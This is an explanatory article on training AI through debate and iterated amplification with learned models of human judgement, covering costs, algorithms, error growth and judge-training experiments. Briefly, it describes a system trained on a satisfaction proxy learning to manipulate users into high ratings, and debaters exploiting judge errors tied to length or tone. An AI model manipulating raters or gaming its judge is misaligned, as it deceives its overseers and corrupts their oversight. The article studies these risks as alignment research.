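# Learned models of human judgement as training signals for AI debate and amplification

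## Debate, amplification and the cost of human judgement

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In debate, a person picks the winner of an argument between two AI systems. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. Training takes a very large number of these decisions, so the researchers suggested recording a sample, training a model to reproduce it, and letting the model make the rest. A learned system that stands in for a person's decisions is called a *human model*.

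### Tasks that people cannot rate

Every learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sorts these signals by where they come from. A short program can supply the signal when the goal is easy to compute, as with the score in a game of Go. Otherwise, a person can perform the task for the system to copy, or rate the system's attempts. Some tasks are too hard for a person to perform or rate, such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network.

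*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls tasks "beyond human scale" when no one person can do them or take in enough of the material to judge whether a system has done them well. Waiting for results is possible but slow. Evidence on a transit design, for example, takes about ten years to arrive. Training can instead reward a measurable proxy for success, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system trained hard on that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

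Much more ordinary questions can also be hard to judge. Whether a particular injury amounts to malpractice depends on both medicine and law, as Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Other questions need more thought than a rater has time for, and quick answers tend to reflect the rater's biases.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the gap more exact using complexity theory, which ranks problems by the resources needed to solve them. It treats the person as a procedure H that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. A system that only copies the person's answers is limited to H(q) for a question q. Rating goes further, because the system can search for an answer x that the person accepts, H(q, x) = 1, even if the person could never have found x. But the person will also accept an x whose flaw is too subtle for them to notice. Debate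 adds an opponent who looks for an objection y, and x succeeds only if the person still accepts it after hearing any possible objection: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further round of debate adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players with a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the judge only rates answers, without a debate, the method reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Human judges don't follow a fixed procedure, and no trained system plays perfectly.

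### How the two methods work

In a debate, two AI systems, usually copies of the same one, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only this line of argument, not about other destinations or their merits. One line is enough because each player would have chosen a better one if it existed, so the line they took is evidence about the lines they didn't take. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to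 refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

Iterated amplification puts the same holiday question to a person, H, who has several copies of the system under training, X, as assistants. H might split the list of destinations in half, ask X for the best place in each half, and choose between the two winners. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team. X then learns to give the team's answer on its own, and the improved X assists H with the next batch of questions. At the start X answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions H can answer alone. Later H mostly coordinates the copies of X. The procedure needs the team to do better than a single copy of X, but even a small advantage gives X something to learn. Amplification is also deeper than debate on a question like this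 one. Halving a list of 1,024 destinations down to single places takes ten levels, while debate needs only two statements if the judge can rank any pair.

### Counting the calls on people

Debate needs one human decision per game, the verdict. Amplification needs a decision from the human, H, for every subquestion and another for the final answer, so a question with k subquestions takes k + 1 decisions. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each question took between 3 and 10 decisions.

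Debate training requires many judgements because debaters learn by reinforcement learning, which means playing many games and shifting towards whatever earns reward. In the only machine experiment in the 2018 debate paper, two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in turn to a judge, in this case a small image classifier. Before each move the players searched through 10,000 trial continuations, and the judge scored every one, making 60,000 scores per six-move game. The researchers played the game three times against each of the nine possible lies, so a single image required about 1.6 million scores. Current training uses fewer judgements per game but still needs many. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) collected eight verdicts on every attempt and used the average as the reward.

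A million judgements is therefore a modest round figure for a training run. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might take millions to tens of millions of short human interactions, from thousands or tens of thousands of people. At ten minutes each:

1,000,000 judgements × 10 minutes = 10,000,000 minutes ≈ 167,000 hours

That is about 83 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. Ten minutes is, if anything, low. Irving and Askell asked the judges of their trial debates to stop at 15 to 20 minutes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, allowed 15 minutes for one six-turn debate and paid $4.50, or $18 an hour. The table uses their hourly rate throughout.

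| Human judgements | Minutes each | Hours | Working years | Cost at $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 167,000 | 83 | $3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 250,000 | 125 | $4.5 million |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 1,670,000 | 833 | $30 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,670 | 0.8 | $30,000 |

A large AI company could afford three million dollars, although the $18 rate pays for online participants, not specialists. Delay is probably the worse problem. The debaters change after every training step, so the verdicts on one batch have to come in before the next batch begins. In a run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 debates each, waiting for verdicts would take a week with 1,000 judges on duty day and night, and about ten weeks with 100. Researchers usually need more than one run. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gathered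 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models.

Making each verdict quicker would help, and a theoretical result suggests how far this could go. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, and Bob points to one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value Alice gave for that gate and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. The result assumes that the judge never errs and that the dispute reduces to logic. Even then, it would shorten the ten minutes each verdict takes without reducing the number of verdicts needed, which would still be a million.

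### Letting a model answer for the person

Using a learned model of human judgement as a training signal predates both debate and amplification. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues, described direct human reward as "prohibitively expensive" for systems that train for hundreds or thousands of hours, and aimed to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. People compared pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour. A second model, the reward predictor, learned from these comparisons which clip a person would prefer, and the system then trained on the predictor's scores. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), people had to give feedback on as little as 1% of the system's actions. If the same fraction held for debate, the million judgements would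 fall to 10,000 (the last row of the table), which one person could supply in under a year. It may not hold, because arguments are much harder to judge than clips of one or two seconds.

Irving and colleagues applied the idea to debate. People judge some of the games, a model learns to predict their verdicts, and the model judges most of the others. Christiano and colleagues applied it to amplification with a *human predictor*, H', which learns how the human, H, splits questions and combines answers, and then replaces H in producing training data for X.

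Both proposals assume that the person's part is easier to learn than the machine's. Debate assumes that judging an argument takes less skill than making one, so the model judge can be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data. Amplification assumes that splitting a question is easier than solving it. Early figures support this assumption. On five toy problems, ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples, while amplification consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem. But H in those experiments was a hand-written algorithm with simple, regular behaviour rather than a person, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more consultations.

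### Imitating, predicting and asking

Three quite different procedures pass under the name of replacing the human, and the differences matter for what can go wrong.

*Imitation learning* trains a model on records of what people did so that it does the same in similar situations. The human predictor H' is trained this way. It outputs an action, such as the next subquestion, and each action affects the steps that follow.

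Predicting a verdict is a narrower task. The model reads a finished debate and estimates the probability that a person would pick each side. It doesn't need to be able to argue, or to phrase the reasons as the person would. Because it predicts what people would decide, its predictions can be checked directly. Irving and colleagues recommend showing the same debate to the model and to a person and comparing the results.

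A language model can give its own verdict without any record of human decisions on the task. A prompt describes what counts as winning, and the model picks the winner. When such verdicts supply the reward, the method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harms. The method is attractive because machine labels are much cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a label costs $0.06 from a machine and $0.67 from a person. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 2026 figures of under one cent for a machine's label and a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, for a person's.

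In the notation of the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLAIF replaces P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ on prompt x, with a model's own P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). A verdict predictor estimates P_human, and more human verdicts can correct it. P_AI is a different quantity that may be close to P_human or far from it.

A legal experiment shows that judging well and predicting human judges can be different things. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the cases that real judges had decided in earlier experiments, under nearly the same conditions. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its formalism closely matched that of a group of students. Whether this made it a better or worse judge is debatable, but its decisions did not accurately predict those of the judges.

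The phrase *model judge* can mean a model trained on human verdicts or one that is only prompted. The 2018 plan was to use trained judges. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's public summary, refers to "models trained from sparse human judgements". Kenton and colleagues instead used an off-the-shelf language model to judge their debaters and never updated it.

### People in the machines' place

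In 2019, Irving and Askell considered machine learning "too primitive" for interesting debates in ordinary language, so they proposed using people as debaters until it improved. Two people would debate, one of them instructed to lie, and a third would judge. They had tried this informally with experts in theoretical computer science debating before a lay judge. In one early debate, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never found out what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, letting the judge ask questions solved this problem.

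AI systems have since matched human debaters at persuasion, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

The 2019 substitution replaced the machine debaters with people, whereas a human model replaces the human judge while machines debate. An experiment with people in every role can test whether human judgement is good enough to train on, but it takes even more human hours per debate. A human model can supply enough judgements for training, but using one assumes that the judgements it learned from were worth copying.

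Irving and Askell, who pictured debate as an amplifier, had a reason to doubt that this is always so. A judge who drops a bias once it is pointed out will reward debaters for exposing it, and debate then gives better answers than the judge could reach alone, while a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias will reward debaters for feeding it. If that is right, debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm when they are below it. Irving and Askell called this idea an intuition and allowed that the threshold could differ widely from question to question.

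People may not judge well enough for debate to help them reliably, since Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks shifted human verdicts towards whichever side used them. Debate may also affect a model differently from the people it replaces. In the study by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others.

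## Predicting the human's decisions in iterated amplification

The human predictor, H', only splits questions and combines answers, but X learns from those combined answers. The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues ran on their five toy problems shows where H' can introduce mistakes.

### Four processes at once

Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. H answers a small sample of questions with help from X. For each question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁, X returns an answer A₁, and after k such rounds H gives a final answer A. The system records the transcript τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).
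2. H' trains on the transcripts. It learns to predict the entries that came from H, which are the subquestions and the final answer.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X. The system keeps only each question and its final answer, (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs, by ordinary supervised learning, to give A when asked Q.

Only the transcripts take human time. X has to produce each answer in one step, without seeing the subquestions that led to it, and may use a very different method from H's. When H' asks Q₁, X answers directly from what it has learned so far, so each training pair involves only one level of splitting. Deeper levels build up during training, as X learns the answers to easier questions and can then supply them as subanswers to harder ones.

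H' also works with much less information than X. Many questions come with a large context, such as a hundred-page design document. X reads all of it, while H and H' read only the questions and answers exchanged so far and can ask about small parts of the context. In the experiments they did this through "primitive questions", each of which looked up one fact and was always answered correctly. A person can therefore direct work on material too long to read. But H' can't catch a subanswer that contradicts the document unless it asks about the right passage.

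### One power of a permutation

The simplest of the five problems is to apply a permutation repeatedly. A permutation σ maps each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two numbers mapped to the same one. The task is to find σⁿ(x), the result of applying σ to x n times, for n up to 63, given only the value of σ for each number in the set.

H halves the number of moves. To find where 12 moves lead, it asks where 6 moves lead and then where 6 more lead from there. If the number is odd, it adds one move at the end, which it can look up.

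Suppose the permutation σ follows the loop 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1, and the question is to find σ¹³(1).

| Entry in the transcript | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Q | drawn at random | What is σ¹³(1)? |
| Q₁ | H | What is σ⁶(1)? |
| A₁ | X | 3 |
| Q₂ | H | What is σ⁶(3)? |
| A₂ | X | 8 |
| Q₃ | H | What is σ(8)? |
| A₃ | looked up | 5 |
| A | H | 5 |

H' has to predict the four entries marked H, which is easy because the experiments used binary for the number of moves. Thirteen is 1101 and six is 110, so halving means deleting the last digit. Everything else in H's entries is copying, and H' had a built-in mechanism for copying symbols from earlier steps. X's task is much harder because it must learn to go from a permutation it has never seen to the result of 13 moves without any intermediate questions.

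At first X can't answer σ⁶(1), so its answers in the transcript are nonsense. But H can do two or three moves by lookup alone, so X learns those. Once X answers those reliably, H and X together can do four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63 at the fifth level. The answer for 13 moves depends on answers for six, which depend on answers for three.

### Why H' has to keep learning

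H' predicts how H responds to subanswers from X, which changes throughout training. A predictor trained only on early transcripts would learn to predict little more than how H responds to nonsensical subanswers.

The shortest-path problem shows this well. X has to give the distance between two points, x and y, in a network of one-way links. H first checks whether x links directly to y. If it doesn't, H asks X for the first point on the path to y and checks that x links to it. If the check fails, H returns a question mark. If it succeeds, H asks X for the distance from that point to y and adds one. Training starts with networks of 8 points and 16 links, where a random guess passes the check only about one time in four. Most early transcripts therefore end in a question mark, and H' has few examples of H adding one to a distance to learn from, although such examples become the usual case as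 X improves.

The training process itself causes this distribution shift. A similar problem affects any imitator whose own actions determine what it meets next. Christiano and colleagues dealt with it by collecting fresh transcripts and updating H' throughout the run. They also slowed the change down. H' consulted a running average of X over about 1,000 training batches, which early experiments suggested made training more stable, and the problems grew harder only when X could predict at least 85% of the team's answers.

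New transcripts take almost no effort to collect when H is a program. If H is a person, human labellers have to stay available to provide them until X stops changing, which brings back some of the delay that H' was supposed to remove.

### What the five experiments measured

The number of calls to H varied by a factor of four across the problems.

| Problem | What X has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
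| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through earlier variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where a number ends up after up to 63 moves | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to the tree that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

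H followed the most complicated procedures for the two problems at the bottom of the table. With only five problems this is just a hint, but it suggests that what it takes to predict H depends on how complicated H's behaviour is, and a person's behaviour is far more complicated than that of any of these programs.

These counts are small next to the tens of millions of examples in supervised learning, and amplification took only modestly more training steps. It roughly doubled the computation per question, because the system had to generate each answer itself by running both X and H' several times. X then trained on each answer about ten times before the system discarded it, so generating answers took about as much computation as learning from them. A second machine generated the answers in parallel, so this work did not add to the training time.

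These figures show that X can learn from a predictor trained on a small sample of decisions, but not that a model can learn to split questions as a person does, because H was a hand-written algorithm in all five cases. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such "messy real world decompositions". H followed fixed rules, with an occasional random choice, and wrote sentences of two to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30. People word the same subquestion in many ways and may change their minds about how to begin.

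The researchers had another advantage that a real project would lack. Because they knew H's rules, they could choose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was also likely to appear as a training question. X was therefore trained on the kinds of subquestions H would ask. A project that starts from questions of real interest has to work out what subquestions people will ask and add them to the training set.

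The most important difference is where the goal comes from. Suppose H is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong, then split these questions further into likely delays, construction costs, interest rates and so on. At some point H has to decide how to weigh costs now against costs in thirty years, or how much risk to accept, and no measurement can settle that. The goal exists only in how H combines the answers, and X is supposed to learn it from that. If H' consistently gives too little weight to distant costs, X will learn to do the same, and no other part of the system contains the correct weighting. With permutations, anyone can compute the right answer and notice such an error.

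### How errors grow with depth

Even small mistakes by H' can add up, because each answer depends on others below it. Suppose that H' combines answers wrongly 1% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that every combination needs two correct subanswers. Write a(d) for the accuracy at depth d, and set a(0) = 1 because lookups are always right. Then:

a(d) = 0.99 × a(d − 1)²

A full tree of depth d contains 2^d − 1 combinations, and all of them have to be right, so:

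a(d) = 0.99^(2^d − 1)

| Depth | Combinations | Accuracy with 1% errors | Accuracy with 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The permutation problem goes no deeper than depth 5, at 32 to 63 moves. At depth 10, keeping the final answer 90% reliable would require H' to make at most about one error in 10,000 combinations, and people are probably less consistent than that when they repeat their own judgements.

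The calculation leaves out X's own mistakes. If X also miscopies 1% of the team's answers at every level, its accuracy at depth 5 falls from 73% to 54%. Christiano and colleagues saw both kinds of loss on the permutation problem. X was always less accurate than the team it copied, and at each depth the team was slightly less accurate than X was one level down. The losses were small enough for training to succeed, presumably because H' could learn a simple program almost perfectly.

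The calculation is too pessimistic in other respects. It treats every error as fatal, although H can include checks. To find the first point on a route, the shortest-path program got two candidates, discarded any that x didn't link to, and kept the one nearer the destination. One bad subanswer then does no harm if the other is good. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If H' always mishandles one kind of question, its errors cluster in the same trees. Average accuracy is then higher than the formula gives, but the affected questions are answered wrongly every time.

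X may even remove some errors. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn described a project, funded by Christiano, to learn whether amplification raises or lowers the rate of failure. He planned to take the 2018 code and make the overseer, the team that X copies, fail on purpose. In his first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (2020), he found that X could become more reliable than the overseer it learned from. This is probably because random errors have no pattern. If the team gets one permutation question in ten wrong, and the wrong answers are scattered, the correct rule still fits the data best, so X learns that rule and not the errors.

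Möhn claimed little for the experiment. The model was tiny and the tasks were easy, and he wrote that most of his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. The result still matters for the calculation above, because it means that random mistakes by H' need not multiply if X smooths them out at each level. X will learn consistent mistakes, however, because they follow a pattern.

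Voting has much the same strength and the same weakness. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. A system with a 1% error rate would expect to fail after about 100 moves. So for each move they sampled answers until one was v votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p, and there is a single wrong alternative, the vote comes out right with probability:

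1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

For p = 0.99, a lead of two votes cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.01%, and a lead of three cuts it to about one in a million. For H' at depth 10, a two-vote lead would raise the accuracy from practically zero to 90%, and a three-vote lead would raise it to 99.9%.

But the method needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. Asking H' again won't help if it has misjudged what the person would do, because it will usually give the same wrong answer. Voting also works best when there is one correct answer, as there is when choosing which disk to move to which peg, but reasonable people can weigh the costs of a transit system differently. Meyerson and colleagues also started with the puzzle already split into moves, so their result covers carrying out a plan but not making one.

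### Versions with people in them

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described the same loop under the name *imitative amplification*, with a model M in the role of X and no separate H'. Hubinger noted in passing that M could replace the person a fixed fraction of the time, or whenever M is confident, and considered the result "effectively the same".

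That holds only if M behaves in that role as the person would, and his argument for safety depends on it. With unlimited data and perfect training, M would match what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who consult one another. The hope is that designers can make such a tree safe by choosing and instructing the people in it. If a predictor replaces those people, the argument holds only as far as the predictor matches them on the questions that arise deep in the tree, and people may never have answered any of those. Hubinger also raised the possibility that some problems need a flash of insight that no division of labour can reproduce, even in a tree of real people.

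There is little evidence on how well people do this work. Ought, a research non-profit, studied the question. Its head, Stuhlmüller, described its early experiments as small, with participants who already knew the theory, and planned longer ones with paid contractors. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was a much larger test, which trained a model to summarise whole novels using judgements from human labellers.

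To simplify the person's role, a fixed program split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually three levels above the passages. Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. A reward model learned to predict their comparisons, and the summariser then trained against it. The reward model was therefore a human model, but it predicted which summary a labeller would prefer, whereas the original H' would have predicted what the labeller would write.

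Using smaller tasks saved a lot of human time. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a whole novel and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. In the time labellers spent producing 100,000 examples and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books. Comparisons were also a better use of time than written examples. For the lowest-level passages, a model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples, and each comparison took about a third as long to collect as an example.

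The summaries were less impressive, with average quality far below that of human summaries. On 40 popular books from 2020, labellers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, a score that human summaries also sometimes received. Labellers complained that summaries listed events without telling a story, confused characters and left out essentials. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

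Wu and colleagues found that whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single step, as the error calculation predicts. An error in summarising *Pride and Prejudice* shows how this happens. In one passage, someone asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Labellers higher up the tree compared each summary with the summaries directly below it, not with the book, so they would have given full marks to a faithful summary of a false report.

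Labellers also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so a predictor trained on their decisions would learn from poorer examples where good ones matter most. More training at the bottom of the tree improved results one level up, and training on the first branch alone did about as well as training on the whole tree. The final version of the large model, which was trained the most, was worse than the one before it, and the researchers never found out why.

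A fixed program could do the splitting because every subtask was another summary. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) went further towards general questions. Programmers wrote a procedure for splitting up questions about scientific papers, inspected where it failed, and revised it, while language models carried out the steps. This puts the person's decisions in code that others can read and correct, so no model has to infer them from transcripts. However, someone must write a new procedure for each kind of task. The procedures so far have been fairly simple, even those that call a model hundreds of times.

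### Language models that do the splitting

Most recent systems have a language model split the task and don't try to copy a particular person. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) puts a long text in a programming environment and prompts a model to write code that splits the text and calls a model on the pieces. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) use one model for everything. The model opens a fresh context for a subproblem, works there, and returns only the answer, much as X returns subanswers to H.

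Scores rose with depth on one test by Zhang and colleagues, although the error calculation might suggest that depth would ruin the results. The test asked for every pair of entries in a long list that met some condition. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With the programming environment but no calls to other models it scored 43.9, and with one, two and three levels of calls it scored 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0. A mistake in one branch of this task spoils only some of the pairs, and the rest still earn credit. On questions about computer code, which have a single right answer, the score rose from 62 to 66 at the second level and fell to 58 at the third.

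They also trained a small model to do the splitting, by imitation learning from 1,000 recorded runs from a much larger language model. H' learns in nearly the same way, but from people. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28%. In the experiments with GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues gave the splitting to GPT-5 and the subquestions to the smaller GPT-5-mini, because this struck a good balance between ability and cost. This raises a question about the original plan for amplification, in which H' was expected to need very little data because splitting was assumed to be the easier job. Cost explains part of the choice, since there are many calls on subquestions, but the choice still suggests that good splitting can take a strong model.

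Other groups train the splitting model by reinforcement learning and call it an *orchestrator*. In *E³-Orch* (2026), only the orchestrator learns. Its reward depends on how well the task turns out, the resources the work uses and whether its plans are complete enough to carry out. *AOrchestra* (2026) also has a trainable orchestrator, which creates helpers as it needs them. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well existing models orchestrate. Its rules resemble those for H' in that the orchestrator may not answer the task itself and cannot see part of the material.

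Companies have only partly disclosed how far their commercial products do this. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the makers of Kimi Agent Swarm say they train its orchestrator by reinforcement learning, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their coding agents divide work but not whether the agents are trained to do so. The survey found no method for training the decision of when to stop. The 2018 algorithm did not need this decision because it used a fixed number of subquestions.

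These rewards depend on the tasks' scores, not on whether a language model splits a task as a person would, though its way of splitting may well resemble a person's because it has read a great deal of human writing. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2018 that with an outside measure of quality, a person doesn't need to propose how to split the task, because an AI system can search for whatever works best. They wanted H' for tasks without such a measure, like the transit system. Success on scored tasks shows that language models can split questions competently, but not whether they would make the trade-offs a person would.

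Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects AI systems to imitate or take over some human judgements as people come to trust them, and calls the form of human involvement an open question. The roles could be reversed, so that the model splits the task and a person answers the parts it is unsure of. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 416 human raters. The model filled in the parts it was confident about, and the raters could edit its answers. On one set of factual questions, the model filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the rater nothing to answer.

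Across all eight sets of questions, groups of three raters were right 64.5% of the time with the model's help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the difference. If the help did cause it, transcripts of such sessions would make poor training data for a human predictor, since many of the decisions in them would really be the model's.

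## Predicting the judge's verdict in debate

A human model has to predict less in debate than in amplification, because it only estimates how likely each side is to win. The debaters then train on that estimate.

### From transcript to reward

Write τ for the transcript of a debate between Alice and Bob, and p(τ) for the probability that the judge picks Alice. Each debater's reward is its share of that probability:

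Alice's reward = p(τ)

Bob's reward = 1 − p(τ)

The two debaters' rewards always add up to one, so one can gain only if the other loses. A single human verdict would give 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. A predicted probability also shows how close the debate was, so the debaters can learn more from each debate.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Alice solves a maths problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a language model reads both and gives eight independent verdicts. If six go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. If Bob then writes another critique of the same solution and only three of the eight verdicts go to Alice, he receives 0.625. Training compares each of his rewards with their average, 0.4375, so it makes the second critique more likely and the first less likely. The truth of a critique affects Bob's reward only if it affects the verdicts.

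Because training compares attempts with one another, a model judge doesn't have to reproduce people's verdicts exactly. Suppose people would pick Alice 70% of the time after one statement and 60% of the time after another. A model that predicts 85% and 75% overestimates both by 15 points but still gives the more convincing statement the higher reward. A model that predicts 70% and 75% is closer on average, but it trains Alice to make the less convincing statement. The harmful errors are those that vary with something the debaters control, such as the length or tone of a speech, and debaters tend to find these errors during training.

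### A judge that saw six pixels

The first model judge was the small image classifier in Irving and colleagues' 2018 digit game. They trained it on labelled pictures of digits, giving it only six randomly chosen nonzero pixels from each. After 30,000 batches of 128 pictures, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. A version given four pixels reached 48.2%.

The researchers then froze the judge. Each player claimed a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and the two then chose the pixels, which neither could fake. The player whose digit got the higher score from the judge won. In terms of the reward formula, the game rounded p(τ) to 1 or 0.

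| Pixels shown | Random pixels, judge picks from ten digits | Debate, judge picks from ten digits | Debate, judge picks between the two claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues first report a rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but part of that rise comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. In the middle column, the judge still chooses among all ten. The liar doesn't have to name a digit in advance and wins if the judge makes any wrong guess, yet debate still adds 15 points with six pixels. The last column is also stricter than it looks, because the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work.

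A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. The rule prevented an honest player from disproving an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

The judge in this experiment learned from the true digits, not from human verdicts. The experiment only assumes that a judge seeing a small part of the evidence resembles a person who can't take in a whole problem. It does show that a judge trained on random evidence can cope when opponents choose the evidence, at least when they can't fake it.

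Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the players would have required the right answers during the game, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described the opposite choice, a judge trained extensively on questions whose answers the experimenters know. Such a judge learns to give the correct answer, even when people would have chosen another. Using it on questions without known answers assumes that its skill carries over.

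### A judge trained on human verdicts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) came much closer to the original plan. Its debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer, the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and each gave two speeches.

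The judge was OpenAI's language model GPT-4-Turbo, which initially gave overconfident probabilities. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, it also agreed with the adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained it further on human verdicts from two earlier experiments, covering 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. Each verdict included the person's choice and their confidence, from 50% to 100%.

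After this training, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right. The best probabilities were those the model assigned to each debater's name as its next word, rather than the percentages it wrote out.

Arnesen and colleagues kept all the human verdicts, though about 10% may have been wrong. Mistaken verdicts are useful for training a model to predict what people decide, but they are noise for a model meant to find the right answer. The researchers leaned towards finding the right answer. They counted the judge as correct when it gave more than half its probability to the right answer. For some consultancies, they also paired the adviser's first speech with the verdict a person reached after the third, because no earlier verdict existed. They defended this partly by arguing that later verdicts are more accurate,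 but a model meant strictly to predict people would need the verdict that goes with the text it reads.

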